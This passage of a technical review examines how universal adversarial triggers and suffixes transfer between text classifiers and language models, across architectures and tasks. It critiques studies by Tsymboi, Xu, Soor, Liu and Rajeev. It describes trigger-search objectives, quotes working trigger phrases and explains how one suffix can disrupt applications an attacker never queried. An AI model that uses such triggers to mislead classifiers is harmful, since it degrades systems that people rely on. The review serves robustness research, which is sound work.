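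Li and colleagues note that this is the opposite of what Yuan and colleagues found for synonym swaps, where architecture mattered more than word vectors. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Yuan and colleagues compared random vectors and three sets that give each word a fixed vector. Li and colleagues' largest and most consistent gap was between fixed vectors and BERT's, which come from a whole pre-trained transformer. Yuan and colleagues would have counted much of that difference under architecture and tokenisation. The Yelp results still suggest that a trigger can depend on the particular set of word vectors.

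### Triggers moved between full models

The triggers that Wallace and colleagues found for SNLI transferred almost perfectly to a model they hadn't used in the search. They searched on ESIM and Decomposable Attention together, then tested the triggers on a version of Decomposable Attention with ELMo vectors. The trigger "nobody" cut accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.03% for ESIM, 0.15% for Decomposable Attention and 0.50% for the ELMo version.

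Transfer was less reliable in reading comprehension. One trigger made BiDAF, an LSTM-based model, answer "donald trump" to 48.3% of "who" questions. The same trigger worked on 21.9% of questions with QANet, which uses convolution and self-attention instead of an LSTM, 15.4% with a character-based model and 4.2% with an ELMo-based one. As with synonym swaps, searching on an ensemble improved transfer. The resulting trigger worked on fewer questions with BiDAF (34.4%) but on more with QANet (28.9%), the character-based model (33.5%) and the ELMo-based model (7.3%).

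Song and colleagues transferred their more natural triggers between an LSTM and a BERT classifier, both trained on SST. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Correct label | Found on LSTM, tested on BERT | Found on BERT, tested on LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 13.91 | 41.26 |
| Negative | 51.19 | 25.33 |

BERT was not consistently harder to fool with transferred triggers. The losses averaged over the two labels were about 33 points in both directions. The asymmetry that Yuan and colleagues found for synonym swaps may therefore not apply to triggers, though this test used only one pair of models.

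Tsymboi and colleagues tested whether three-word triggers transfer between BERT-family models trained on the same dataset. The table shows fooling rates in per cent for triggers found with a version of Wallace and colleagues' method. The MRPC task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases.

| Found on → tested on | MRPC | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT → RoBERTa | 60.5 | 22.0 | 17.7 |
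| RoBERTa → BERT | 55.5 | 18.0 | 36.9 |
| BERT → ALBERT | 6.7 | 34.6 | 31.0 |
| ALBERT → BERT | 22.8 | 45.6 | 30.6 |
| RoBERTa → ALBERT | 15.3 | 20.4 | 34.1 |
| ALBERT → RoBERTa | 33.9 | 39.0 | 24.2 |

Triggers from the same search had fooling rates of about 42–51% on QNLI and SST-2 and 48–71% on MRPC when tested on the models they were made for. They often kept much of their effect on other models, but no pair of models consistently shared triggers well. BERT and RoBERTa, for example, shared them well on MRPC but poorly on QNLI, so a similar architecture is not enough to predict how well a trigger will transfer.

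Tsymboi and colleagues also developed a search for words that disturb one of the model's inner layers rather than its final output. When moved to another model, its triggers had fooling rates 9.3 points higher on average than those from the older method. However, the researchers chose among the new triggers by checking the second model's answers on separate texts, and they didn't do this for the older method. One of the best triggers, "unsuitable improper whether", had a fooling rate of 37.5% on BERT and 34.7% on RoBERTa for film-review sentiment. Two of its three words are negative, so a human reader might also hesitate over some of the reviews containing it.

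## Does a phrase found on one task mislead a separate model trained for another?

Liu and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned classifier performs only one task, so an attacker who wants to disrupt a second task has to attack a second model. The attacker would not need to search for a new phrase if one found on the first model also worked on the second. Tsymboi and colleagues tested this on three tasks: sentiment (SST-2), paraphrase (MRPC) and QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question. They used separate BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT classifiers for each task, and tested three-word triggers found for one task on classifiers of the same model type for another.

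*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review that also covers text, concludes that attacks on text classifiers transfer when the models have similar architectures and word vectors. Two classifiers fine-tuned from the same BERT have the same architecture and start with identical word vectors, which favours transfer between them.

### Disturbing a hidden layer

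The layerwise search by Tsymboi and colleagues targets one of the model's twelve inner layers instead of its final output. The researchers expected the disturbance to carry through to the prediction. For a chosen layer $l$, their method looks for the trigger $t$ that maximises

$$\sum_{x}\left\|J_l(t_n;x)\,(t-t_n)\right\|_q^q,$$

where $t_n$ is the current trigger and $x$ is a text in the batch. The matrix $J_l$ contains derivatives, which estimate how much each number in the layer's output changes when the trigger's word vectors change. The formula raises the size of each change to the power $q$ and adds up the results.

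A high $q$ favours triggers that change a few numbers a lot. With $q=2$, changing one number by 3 scores 9, while changing two numbers by 2.5 each scores 12.5. With $q=10$, the first scores 59,049 and the second about 19,000. High values of $q$ generally worked better, and the transfer tests used $q=10$.

Scoring every word in the vocabulary this way would take too long, so the researchers treated each position in the trigger as a weighted mix of all the words and used the gradient of the objective to shortlist ten words per position. Of the triggers built from these words, they kept the one that changed the most predictions, so the model's final output still influenced the choice.

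They had reason to expect better transfer from the lower and middle layers. Classifiers fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model start with the same weights, and Merchant and colleagues found in 2020 that fine-tuning mainly changes the higher layers. The layers below them might therefore keep weaknesses from pre-training that classifiers for different tasks share. A search on the final output is more likely to find words tied to one task's labels.

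### What happened when the task changed

The table gives fooling rates in per cent. "Ordinary" triggers come from Wallace and colleagues' search, adapted to work without correct labels.

| Found on → tested on | ALBERT, ordinary | ALBERT, layerwise | BERT, ordinary | BERT, layerwise | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, layerwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC → QNLI | 9.5 | 21.9 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 31.4 | 25.6 |
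| MRPC → SST-2 | 5.4 | 32.5 | 11.8 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| QNLI → MRPC | 13.6 | 14.0 | 32.9 | 35.5 | 22.7 | 40.9 |
| QNLI → SST-2 | 9.0 | 31.7 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 8.9 |
| SST-2 → MRPC | 8.6 | 22.8 | 29.7 | 64.8 | 18.1 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 → QNLI | 31.3 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 21.2 | 14.0 | 15.9 |

Ordinary triggers lost most of their effect on models trained for a different task. Their average fooling rate was about 16%, compared with about 51% on their original models and 30% on a different type of model trained for the same task. Layerwise triggers averaged 23.5% across tasks, 7.1 points higher than ordinary triggers.

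Layerwise triggers did better in 13 of the 18 tests, but the gains were uneven, with a median of only about two points. The average gain was 13.6 points on ALBERT, 5.0 on BERT and 2.8 on RoBERTa. BERT's average gain is due entirely to a jump from 29.7% to 64.8% for triggers moved from SST-2 to MRPC. In the other five BERT tests, layerwise triggers did one point worse on average.

Sentiment was the hardest task to disrupt with triggers found on other tasks. Ordinary triggers from the other two tasks changed only 2.8–11.8% of SST-2 predictions. Layerwise triggers changed about 32% on ALBERT but less than 10% on BERT and RoBERTa. Triggers transferred more easily in the other direction. BERT triggers found on SST-2 changed 27.5% of QNLI predictions, while those found on QNLI changed 2.8% of SST-2 predictions. This may be because MRPC and QNLI require the model to compare two texts, and extra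 words in one can disturb the comparison, whereas a film review still contains its original words of praise or criticism.

### An advantage in choosing the trigger

Tsymboi and colleagues did not compare the two methods on equal terms. For the ordinary method, they took the best trigger on the original task and applied it to the new one. For the layerwise method, they took the best trigger from each layer and tried them all on the target model, using up to 256 texts from another dataset for the target task (IMDB for sentiment, PAWS for paraphrase and WikiQA for questions and answers). They then measured the best of these triggers on the real test set.

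An attacker could do this without the target's training data, but would have to send the target model a few thousand queries. Unlike the ordinary triggers, the layerwise ones therefore benefited from information about the new task.

Picking the best of twelve triggers can produce a gain even if the search method is no better. If twelve equally good triggers had fooling rates that varied randomly, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the best would be about seven points above average, which is the whole reported gain. Tsymboi and colleagues acknowledge that tuning was crucial to their method's advantage and that a fairer comparison is possible. On the original models, where they also chose the best of many layerwise settings, the two methods were almost equal, with triggers of up to three words averaging 38.9% for the layerwise method and 38.4% for the ordinary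 one across five datasets.

The ordinary triggers are therefore clearer evidence that a fixed phrase found on one task can mislead a model trained for another. An attacker with access only to the first model can expect results closer to 16% than to 23.5%.

### How much would random words have done?

Tsymboi and colleagues didn't test random phrases, so it is unclear how much of even that 16% comes from the search. Any three words in front of a text will change some predictions. The rates of 2.8% and 2.9% on SST-2 may be no higher than random words would produce. The rates of around 30% on MRPC and QNLI are more likely to come from the search, but random words can also change many predictions when a task involves two sentences.

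Random phrases do much more damage if the attacker can choose among them. Song and colleagues generated many random triggers for SNLI and kept the most damaging, which cut the classifier's accuracy to 0% on entailment pairs and 3.45% on neutral ones. On positive film reviews, the most damaging random phrase tested by Arockiaraj and colleagues cut accuracy to 11%, nearly as low as the 8.6% reached with a phrase from the gradient search. A fair control for the layerwise triggers would therefore be the most damaging of twelve random phrases, chosen on the same 256 texts.

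### The ceiling on the fooling rate

The rates for different tasks are also hard to compare because their practical maximum differs. If a trigger forces the answer $B$ on every text, then

$$\text{fooling rate} = 1 - p_B,$$

where $p_B$ is the share of unaltered texts that the classifier labels $B$. This gives 50% on a balanced two-label task. If the classifier gives one answer to 70% of texts and the other to 30%, forcing the rarer answer gives a rate of 70%.

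The direct attacks seem to have reached this limit. The table shows the highest fooling rates (%) for ordinary triggers of up to six words on their original models.

| Dataset | ALBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 52.5 | 50.8 | 48.1 |
| SST-2 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 49.9 |
| MRPC | 67.6 | 70.8 | 69.5 |

Layerwise triggers levelled off at nearly the same rates, within 0.2 points on QNLI and MRPC. Gao and Oates's universal shift of word vectors had also reduced BERT's accuracy on QNLI to about what it would score by giving every pair the same answer. About two-thirds of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so a trigger that made the model always answer "not a paraphrase" would change roughly 70% of its predictions.

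This ceiling is an inference, since Tsymboi and colleagues don't report which answers the models switched to. A trigger that changed predictions in both directions could exceed it.

If this inference is right, ordinary triggers from SST-2 were relatively more effective on BERT's QNLI classifier than on its MRPC classifier. Their fooling rates were similar, 27.5% on QNLI and 29.7% on MRPC, but these are 54% and 42% of the apparent maximums. The layerwise trigger's 64.8% on MRPC is about nine-tenths of the maximum, which suggests that it made the classifier call almost every pair "not a paraphrase". Adding any words to only one sentence of a pair is some reason to give that answer, so a random control would be especially useful here.

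### Do the weaknesses come from pre-training?

The layers attacked provide little support for Tsymboi and colleagues' suggestion that the layerwise triggers may have transferred better because lower and middle layers hold weaknesses from pre-training. With the layers numbered from 0 to 11, 13 of the 18 triggers chosen for transfer came from layers 7 to 10, and only one came from a layer below 4. The researchers found that trigger, "WHY voted beyond", by attacking layer 2 of RoBERTa's QNLI classifier. It changed 40.9% of predictions by RoBERTa's MRPC classifier and 40.4% by ALBERT's QNLI classifier.

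ALBERT's results also fit the explanation poorly. ALBERT uses the same weights in all twelve layers, so fine-tuning can't change its upper layers without changing the lower ones. Yet the layerwise method gained most on ALBERT. In addition, triggers found on a pre-trained model barely affect classifiers later fine-tuned from it.

Some transfer could instead come from coincidences between datasets. Tsymboi and colleagues ranked their trigger words by their PMI with each label. "Whether" was above the 97th percentile for "negative" in SST-2 and for "paraphrase" in MRPC, so it could influence both classifiers through shortcuts that each learned separately. To separate the two explanations, researchers could fine-tune a classifier on data in which the trigger's words are equally common under every label. If the trigger still works, the weakness probably comes from pre-training rather than from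 a dataset artefact.

### Shared weaknesses and shared useful features

A more general argument is that models sharing useful features should also share weaknesses. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, relate the transfer of attacks to the transfer of knowledge. They measure knowledge transfer by keeping a source model fixed, training a linear layer on top of it for the target task, and testing how well the combination performs.

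They use two measures of how well an attack on model 1 transfers to model 2. The first compares the damage with that of a direct attack:

$$\alpha_1 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\text{effect on model 2 of the change fitted to model 1}}{\text{effect on model 2 of the change fitted to model 2}}\right].$$

A value of 1 means the transferred change does as much damage as a direct attack. The second measure, $\alpha_2$, is high when the two models' outputs move in consistently related directions.

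Liang and colleagues show why both $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are necessary with two functions on the interval from −1 to 1. The first is $x^2$, and the second is $x^2$ for positive $x$ and $-x^2$ for negative $x$. Moving $x$ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises both by 0.11. Moving it from −0.5 to −0.6 raises the first by 0.11 and lowers the second by the same amount. The same change always has an equally large effect on both, so $\alpha_1$ is 1. But the functions move in the same direction on one half of the interval and in opposite directions on the other, so $\alpha_2$ is 0, and no linear layer can turn one function into the other.

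The main proof starts with how the models respond to small changes in the input. If $f_S$ is the source model, $f_T$ the target model and $g$ the added linear layer, then

$$\min_g \left\|\nabla f_T - \nabla(g\circ f_S)\right\| = \sqrt{1-R}\;\left\|\nabla f_T\right\|.$$

The number $R$ lies between 0 and 1 and combines the sizes and directions of the output changes when attacks on the target are applied to the source. When $R$ is close to 1, a linear layer on the source can reproduce almost exactly how the target responds to small changes. Liang and colleagues show that, for sufficiently smooth models, similar responses imply similar outputs on slightly shifted data, and vice versa. If the target is also accurate, the source with its new layer will be accurate too.

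The proof applies to small, continuous changes fitted to each input. Replacing a word is a discrete change, and a trigger makes the same change to every text, so the result is only suggestive for universal phrases.

Two of their experiments use text, and the others use images or synthetic data. Both text experiments use BERT classifiers trained on five datasets, with IMDB film reviews as the target and the other four as sources. The researchers fitted each attack to an individual text. The table first shows each source model's accuracy on IMDB after the researchers gave it a new output layer and trained it for one pass through the data, and then shows $\alpha_1$ in both directions.

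| Source dataset | Accuracy on IMDB (%) | $\alpha_1$, IMDB → source | $\alpha_1$, source → IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film-review sentiment) | 89.34 | 0.743 | 0.584 |
| Yelp (business-review sentiment) | 88.81 | 0.562 | 0.648 |
| AG's News (topic) | 87.58 | 0.295 | 0.293 |
| Fake news | 84.06 | 0.028 | 0.150 |

Attacks transferred best between sentiment classifiers, which were also the most useful starting points for IMDB. Attacks transferred less well to and from the topic classifier, and those on the IMDB model had almost no effect on the fake-news classifier. The pattern fits the theory, but there were only four source models, and the reported correlation between $\alpha_1$ and the reused models' confidence was weak, at 0.27.

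Similar weights or similar decision boundaries could also explain such a pattern. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey of attacks on image models, lists both as alternatives to shared features. Classifiers fine-tuned from the same BERT model have similar weights even when their tasks differ. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) describes a related dispute over whether adversarially trained models are better starting points for new tasks. Several studies found that they are, but another argued that robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be a better starting point.

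The trigger results don't clearly follow the pattern the theory suggests. MRPC and QNLI both involve comparing two texts, so their classifiers might share more useful features with each other than with a sentiment classifier. Averaged over the three model types, ordinary triggers from QNLI did slightly better on MRPC than those from SST-2, 23.1% against 18.8%. On QNLI, however, triggers from SST-2 did better than those from MRPC, 24.3% against 19.7%. This is a rough check, because Tsymboi and colleagues didn't measure how useful each classifier's features were for the other tasks.

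### Later work

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the test of fixed phrases on classifiers fine-tuned separately for different tasks. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2025), which shares two authors with the original study, continues the work on hidden layers, but it aims to find sparse universal perturbations and does not replicate the text result.

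The closest recent evidence concerns edits fitted to individual texts. In *Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) attacked groups of separately trained models with the same altered texts. They sent 100 texts to all the models in a group, combined each text with its outputs, and grouped the results into two clusters. They trained substitute classifiers to predict the cluster from the text alone. For each text, they generated edits with several attack methods and kept the edit that fooled the most substitutes.

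In one test on film-review sentences, the altered texts fooled a sentiment classifier 73.57% of the time and a separate emotion classifier 62.27%. If both figures are shares of the same texts, at least about 36% of the texts fooled both models. The altered texts also disrupted an English-to-Chinese translation model. Its BLEU score (overlap with a reference translation, from 0 to 1) was 0.14, compared with 0.24 under the best attack designed only for translation.

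Separately trained models can therefore err on the same altered text even when their tasks differ. But Wang and colleagues trained their substitutes on the outputs of every target model, so they didn't test whether edits found on one task mislead a model trained for an unseen one. Some edits may also have changed the correct answer. For example, their illustration of possible edits changes "I love you" to "I like you", and "love" is one of the six labels in their emotion dataset.

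## Do universal phrases spread further when many tasks share one language model?

If prompt-based classifiers share one language model's weights, a phrase can transfer between tasks as long as it still works when the question changes. A shop might use one model to sort complaints, flag abusive messages and spot fake reviews, asking a different question for each. A phrase that disturbs how the model picks an answer word could disrupt all three tasks. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker could then search for the phrase on a task they can query and use it against applications they have never queried.

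How much the tasks share depends on how the developer builds the classifiers. Some developers train a language model a little more for each task but keep the prompt format it was already trained on. Others keep the weights fixed and change only the prompt.

### Triggers found without any task

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, searched for triggers on RoBERTa-large using only plain text. RoBERTa is pre-trained to fill in hidden words, and a prompt-based classifier reuses this skill. To classify the sentiment of a review, for example, the developer puts "It was" and a blank next to it, then reads "good" in the blank as positive and "bad" as negative.

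For each trigger, the researchers took 512 passages from Wikipedia, hid one word in each, and looked for the phrase that made the hidden words hardest to guess:

$$\arg\min_{t}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log p(y \mid x, t),$$

where $x$ is a passage with a blank, $y$ is the missing word and $t$ is the trigger. They used a gradient search similar to that of Wallace and colleagues. To imitate a prompt, they hid a word near the start or end of the passage and placed the trigger close to it.

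They then trained prompt-based classifiers on six datasets, two of them for sentiment, with only 16 examples per label (64 for fake reviews and fake news). For comparison, they built ordinary fine-tuned classifiers from RoBERTa and made triggers for those. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions that five-token phrases changed.

| Dataset | Prompt-based, random | Prompt-based, trigger | Fine-tuned, random | Fine-tuned, trigger |
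|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 17.7 | 36.0 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| Fake news | 12.8 | 61.8 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Hate speech | 29.2 | 51.1 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| Sentiment (IMDB) | 8.1 | 43.7 | 8.1 | 10.5 |
| Sentiment (SST) | 33.0 | 62.6 | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| News topic (AG's News) | 5.6 | 43.9 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Average | 17.7 | 49.9 | 7.0 | 9.3 |

The average of 49.9% overstates how often a single phrase succeeds, because Xu and colleagues tried three triggers on each text and counted a success if any of them changed the prediction. If the three worked independently, each would need to succeed only about 21% of the time to reach 49.9% together. The random phrases also had three tries, and the same calculation gives about 6% for each of them. The triggers were clearly better than chance, but an attacker who can't see the model's answer wouldn't know which of the three to use.

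The results also varied widely with the wording of the prompt. Each figure averages four prompts, and for AG's News the average was 43.9%, with a spread of plus or minus 38.3 points. Prompts with a few words of ordinary English were more robust than prompts that only put a blank next to the text.

Many of the triggers look like leftover text from web pages, such as labels on buttons for sharing a page or replaying a video. Xu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa learned spurious associations with these words because its pre-training data was not fully cleaned. The triggers would then be an artefact of the pre-training data that every classifier built from the model could inherit. Consistent with this, the triggers became weaker when the classifiers had more training examples for their own task.

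The phrases also worked on classifiers built from a different model. The five-token triggers found on RoBERTa changed an average of 41% of correct predictions by prompt-based classifiers made from BERT-large. Xu and colleagues give no random-phrase results for BERT, so it is unclear how much of this effect came from the search.

### Why fine-tuned classifiers largely escaped

A fine-tuned classifier relies on the marker at the start of the text instead of a blank, so Xu and colleagues searched for triggers that moved the marker's vector as far as possible in the pre-trained model:

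$$\arg\max_{t}\ \sum_{x}\left\|v(x)-v(t;x)\right\|_2,$$

where $v(x)$ is the marker's vector for text $x$ and $v(t;x)$ is its vector once the trigger is present. The resulting five-token triggers beat random words by only 2.3 points on average. Three-token triggers did slightly worse than random words, at 4.0% against 4.8%.

Xu and colleagues plotted the vectors to find out why. Fine-tuning moved the marker's vector far from its original position, but adding the trigger to the fine-tuned classifier hardly moved it. The search had therefore disturbed a vector that fine-tuning later largely replaced. In the prompt-based classifiers, the trigger still shifted the vector at the blank substantially, because the model's task was almost the same as in pre-training.

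This comparison is the closest to a direct test of whether sharing a language model matters, because both kinds of classifier started from the same RoBERTa. The triggers beat random phrases by about two points on the fine-tuned classifiers and by 32 points on the other kind. But the two searches had different goals. The search with the larger effect lowered the probability of the correct word, which pushes the model towards an error. The search for fine-tuned classifiers moved a vector in any direction, which may leave it on the same side of the boundary between labels. Xu and colleagues say only that they haven't yet found better triggers for fine-tuned classifiers. When Tsymboi and colleagues searched on classifiers that had already been fine-tuned, some of their phrases carried over to other tasks.

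*LinkPrompt* (Xu and Wang, 2024) added a second term to the search, favouring triggers whose words tend to follow one another. With the best balance between the two terms, success exceeded 70% on all six datasets. This figure is optimistic because the best balance differed between datasets and an attacker wouldn't know it in advance.

Xu and Wang also added the triggers to prompts for GPT-3.5-turbo, without training it on the tasks. The triggers changed between 24% and 64% of its correct answers. The highest rate was for fake news, where GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time before the attack, so many of its correct answers may have been guesses. The 62% rate on AG's News is more informative, because the model was right 68% of the time before the attack on a task with four labels. However, Xu and Wang report no random-phrase rates for GPT-3.5, so a good deal of the change could be ordinary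 instability.

### One suffix fitted to five tasks

Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, left the language models' weights unchanged and looked for one suffix that would lower accuracy on five tasks. They searched on Qwen2-1.5B, then tested the suffix on Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama-1.1B. All three models are small, with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

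Each model classified a text by scoring possible answer words after "The answer is:". A model may favour "yes" whatever the question, so Soor and colleagues compared each answer's score with its score when the model saw only those three words. Their calibrated loss is

$$\text{CalCE}(x,\delta,y) = -\log\sum_{s\in S(y)}\frac{p(s\mid x,\delta)}{p(s)},$$

where $\delta$ is the suffix, $S(y)$ contains different spellings of the correct answer, such as "yes" and "Yes", and $p(s)$ is the probability of a spelling without any question. A high loss means that the question and suffix together give little support to the correct answer. For example, if "yes" has a probability of 0.6 without a question and 0.3 with the question and suffix, the loss is $-\log(0.3/0.6)$, or about 0.69.

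The calibration has a limited effect on the search because its denominator doesn't depend on the suffix. For an answer with only one spelling, the denominator adds a constant to the loss and can't change which suffix is best. When an answer has several spellings, it changes only how much each one counts.

Like Tsymboi and colleagues, the researchers searched with weighted mixes of tokens, then took the highest-weighted token at each position. They excluded answer words so that the suffix couldn't contain an answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent without the suffix, then the change in percentage points with the four-token suffix.

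| Task | Qwen2-1.5B (used in search) | Phi-1.5 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 91 (−17.2) | 71 (−28.9) | 45 (−2.3) |
| Entailment (RTE) | 83 (−5.5) | 57 (−14.1) | 57 (−9.4) |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 77 (−28.1) | 73 (−45.3) | 73 (−40.6) |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 74 (−16.4) | 69 (−0.8) | 49 (−14.1) |
| Practical reasoning (PIQA) | 64 (−6.3) | 48 (−0.8) | 55 (−3.1) |

Accuracy fell in all 15 tests, but some drops were tiny. The changes are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each task had 128 test examples, so a loss of 0.8 points would be a single example.

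The largest losses may also say little about how well the attack disrupts the task itself. Without the suffix, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama both scored 73% on MRPC, not far above what a model would get by calling every pair a paraphrase. With the suffix, Phi-1.5 scored about 28%, roughly what it would get by calling no pair a paraphrase. Its accuracy fell by the same 45.3 points with suffixes of four, six and ten tokens. Phi-1.5 may therefore have barely compared the sentences even before the attack, and the suffix may have just switched it from one fixed answer to the other. Qwen2's results are better evidence of real errors, because Qwen2 could do most of the tasks before the attack.

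Every batch of training examples mixed all five tasks, so only the models were unseen, although Soor and colleagues describe the suffix as transferring to unseen tasks. The experiment shows that one suffix can harm several tasks when the attacker has examples of each. To test transfer between tasks, the researchers would have to search for a suffix on four tasks and measure the damage on the fifth.

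They didn't test random suffixes either, but their comparison with older methods is a partial control. A four-token suffix found with Wallace and colleagues' search method, using the same mixture of tasks, lowered accuracy by no more than three points in 14 of the 15 tests. The exception was a 12-point fall for TinyLlama on BoolQ, so the new suffix's 14-point effect there may not be unusual. In the other tests, adding any four odd tokens probably wouldn't produce the new suffix's larger effects.

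It is less clear why the suffix works. The search was supposed to reduce the calibrated support for correct answers, yet with Qwen2 this support rose on four of the five tasks while accuracy fell. The suffix may have made all the answer words more likely, but the wrong ones more so.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt reduced the damage in some cases, and Phi-1.5 lost nothing on MRPC. On Qwen2, however, the four-token suffix did more damage on every task with the examples than without them, although Soor and colleagues write that the attack weakened. Their four-example results also repeat several values for SST-2 and BoolQ, which may be a copying error.

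### One commercial model, nine questions

*FlipJev* tested the transfer that Soor and colleagues did not test. Liu and colleagues searched for a suffix on one dataset with one question, then added it to documents from other datasets with other questions. They attacked the same model, Jev, throughout and could see only the probabilities it returned.

Liu and colleagues' search keeps the 16 best suffixes so far and makes 64 new ones by replacing, inserting, deleting or moving words. It ranks these mainly by the average probability of "no" across ten training documents whose correct answer is "yes", then repeats, testing up to 5,000 candidates. They banned words related to the question, such as "team" when the question was about sport, so that the suffix couldn't change the correct answer. They left sentiment out of their totals because added text can change a review's actual sentiment.

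They tested each suffix on 30 new documents (24 for 20 Newsgroups), all of which Jev had correctly and confidently answered "yes".

| Dataset | Subject of the yes-or-no question | Average length (tokens) | Changed to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent abstracts | chemistry or metallurgy | 109 | 67% |
| DBpedia | a company | 66 | 63% |
| TREC | whether a question asks about people | 15 | 57% |
| European human-rights cases | torture or inhuman treatment | 2,163 | 57% |
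| Full arXiv papers | computer science | 2,831 | 50% |
| 20 Newsgroups | space or astronomy | 283 | 42% |
| Yahoo! Answers | sport | 86 | 33% |
| AG's News | sport | 50 | 10% |
| arXiv abstracts | computer science | 261 | 10% |

Altogether, the suffixes changed 114 of 264 answers, or 43%. A neutral note of similar form changed none, so adding text alone didn't cause the effect.

The universal suffixes even did better than suffixes fitted to single documents, which succeeded on 58 of 180 documents (32%). But a universal search could use up to 50,000 queries, testing 5,000 candidates on ten documents each, while a search for one document could use 2,000. Even so, nine universal searches cost only about $27 in total.

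Testing each suffix on the other eight datasets gave 72 combinations, with an average success rate of 18%. The rate was at least 50% in 11 combinations and below 20% in 51.

One suffix, found on full arXiv papers, accounts for much of the average. It changed 90–100% of answers on AG's News, DBpedia, patents, arXiv abstracts and 20 Newsgroups, and 45% on the human-rights cases. The suffixes from the other eight datasets must therefore have changed no more than about 13% of answers on average.

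Document length may explain part of this suffix's success. It worked on only half of the new papers from its own dataset, but those papers are much longer than the documents in the five datasets where it almost always worked. A suffix strong enough to affect a long paper might easily overwhelm a short abstract. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, since TREC and Yahoo! Answers also have short texts and aren't among the five.

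The nine questions are also similar. Each asks whether a text belongs to some category, and each attack turns "yes" into "no". Two of the questions are about sport and two are about computer science, so four of the 72 combinations hardly change the question. One of these four, on arXiv abstracts, is among the five near-total successes.

Further tests suggest that the shared weakness lies in the answer format. Jev can treat a question as a statement to judge true or false, or as a choice between named options. When Liu and colleagues asked the true-or-false questions as a choice between "yes" and "no", five of the suffixes that had worked on the original format changed none of 150 answers. A new search using the choice format on two datasets found suffixes that changed 22 of 60 choice answers but only 2 of 60 true-or-false answers. An attacker can therefore reuse a suffix on questions about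 other subjects, but may need a new one if the developer changes the answer format.

The effect also depends on the exact wording. In a repeat test, the original suffixes changed 46% of answers, while shuffled versions changed none. Most of the suffixes resemble a second question about whether the negative answer is right, and Liu and colleagues suggest that Jev treats this added question as evidence about the original one. The suffixes don't seem to work as commands, because direct instructions to answer "no" had no effect.

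Each combination used only 20 documents, so 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%. The 18% average is also not directly comparable with the 16% that Tsymboi and colleagues found between separately fine-tuned classifiers. Tsymboi and colleagues counted all changed predictions, with an apparent maximum of 50–70%, and had no random control. Liu and colleagues attacked only confident, correct answers, all of which could in principle change, and their random control changed none. Liu and colleagues therefore have stronger evidence that phrases can cross between questions, but it doesn't show that sharing a model raises the average rate.

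All these results also come from one version of one commercial model. Researchers first reported that suffixes designed to defeat chat models' safety training transferred widely, but a later study of 13 open models found that transfer was poor and inconsistent, as Liu and colleagues note.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, tested whether adding ordinary but irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems confuses reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Searching for such sentences on a reasoning model would have been slow and expensive, so they searched on DeepSeek V3 and tested the results on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same company.

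Another language model proposed additions to 1,618 problems that V3 had solved, revising each one up to 20 times. For 574 problems, it found an addition that made V3 fail, and 114 of these altered problems also made R1 fail. People then checked those 114 and found that only 60% still had their original meaning. From the valid cases, the researchers took three sentences that didn't depend on a particular problem: advice to save part of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175.

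They added each of the three sentences to 225 new problems. R1's reported error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and the rate for a smaller model trained on R1's answers rose to 8.0%, about 2.8 times its normal rate. A problem counted as an error if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer.

Even without a trigger, a model is more likely to make at least one error in three attempts than in one. If R1 fails 1.5% of the time on a single attempt, it would fail at least once in three independent attempts $1-0.985^3 = 4.4\%$ of the time. The same calculation for the smaller model gives about 8.2%. If the normal rates refer to single attempts, repetition alone could explain both increases. Mistakes probably cluster on the harder problems, which would reduce the effect of repetition, but the threefold increase is still weak evidence that the triggers cause errors.

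The results for separate sentences avoid this problem.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1, errors relative to normal | Smaller model, errors relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about saving | 1.7 times | 1.94 times |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Suggested answer | 2.0 times | 1.24 times |

The fact about cats had no effect on R1, although Rajeev and colleagues say in their summary that it more than doubles the chance of an error. The suggested answer harmed R1 the most, but it isn't really irrelevant, because it proposes a number. Doubling a 1.5% error rate adds about three or four errors in 225 problems.

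The sentences also made some answers longer. Answers grew to more than one and a half times their original length in 28% of cases for R1 and 26% for OpenAI's o1. An attacker could use this to raise the cost of running a model even when the answer stays correct. The experiment used only maths problems, so it doesn't show whether the same sentences would disrupt another task.

### What happens with meaningless text

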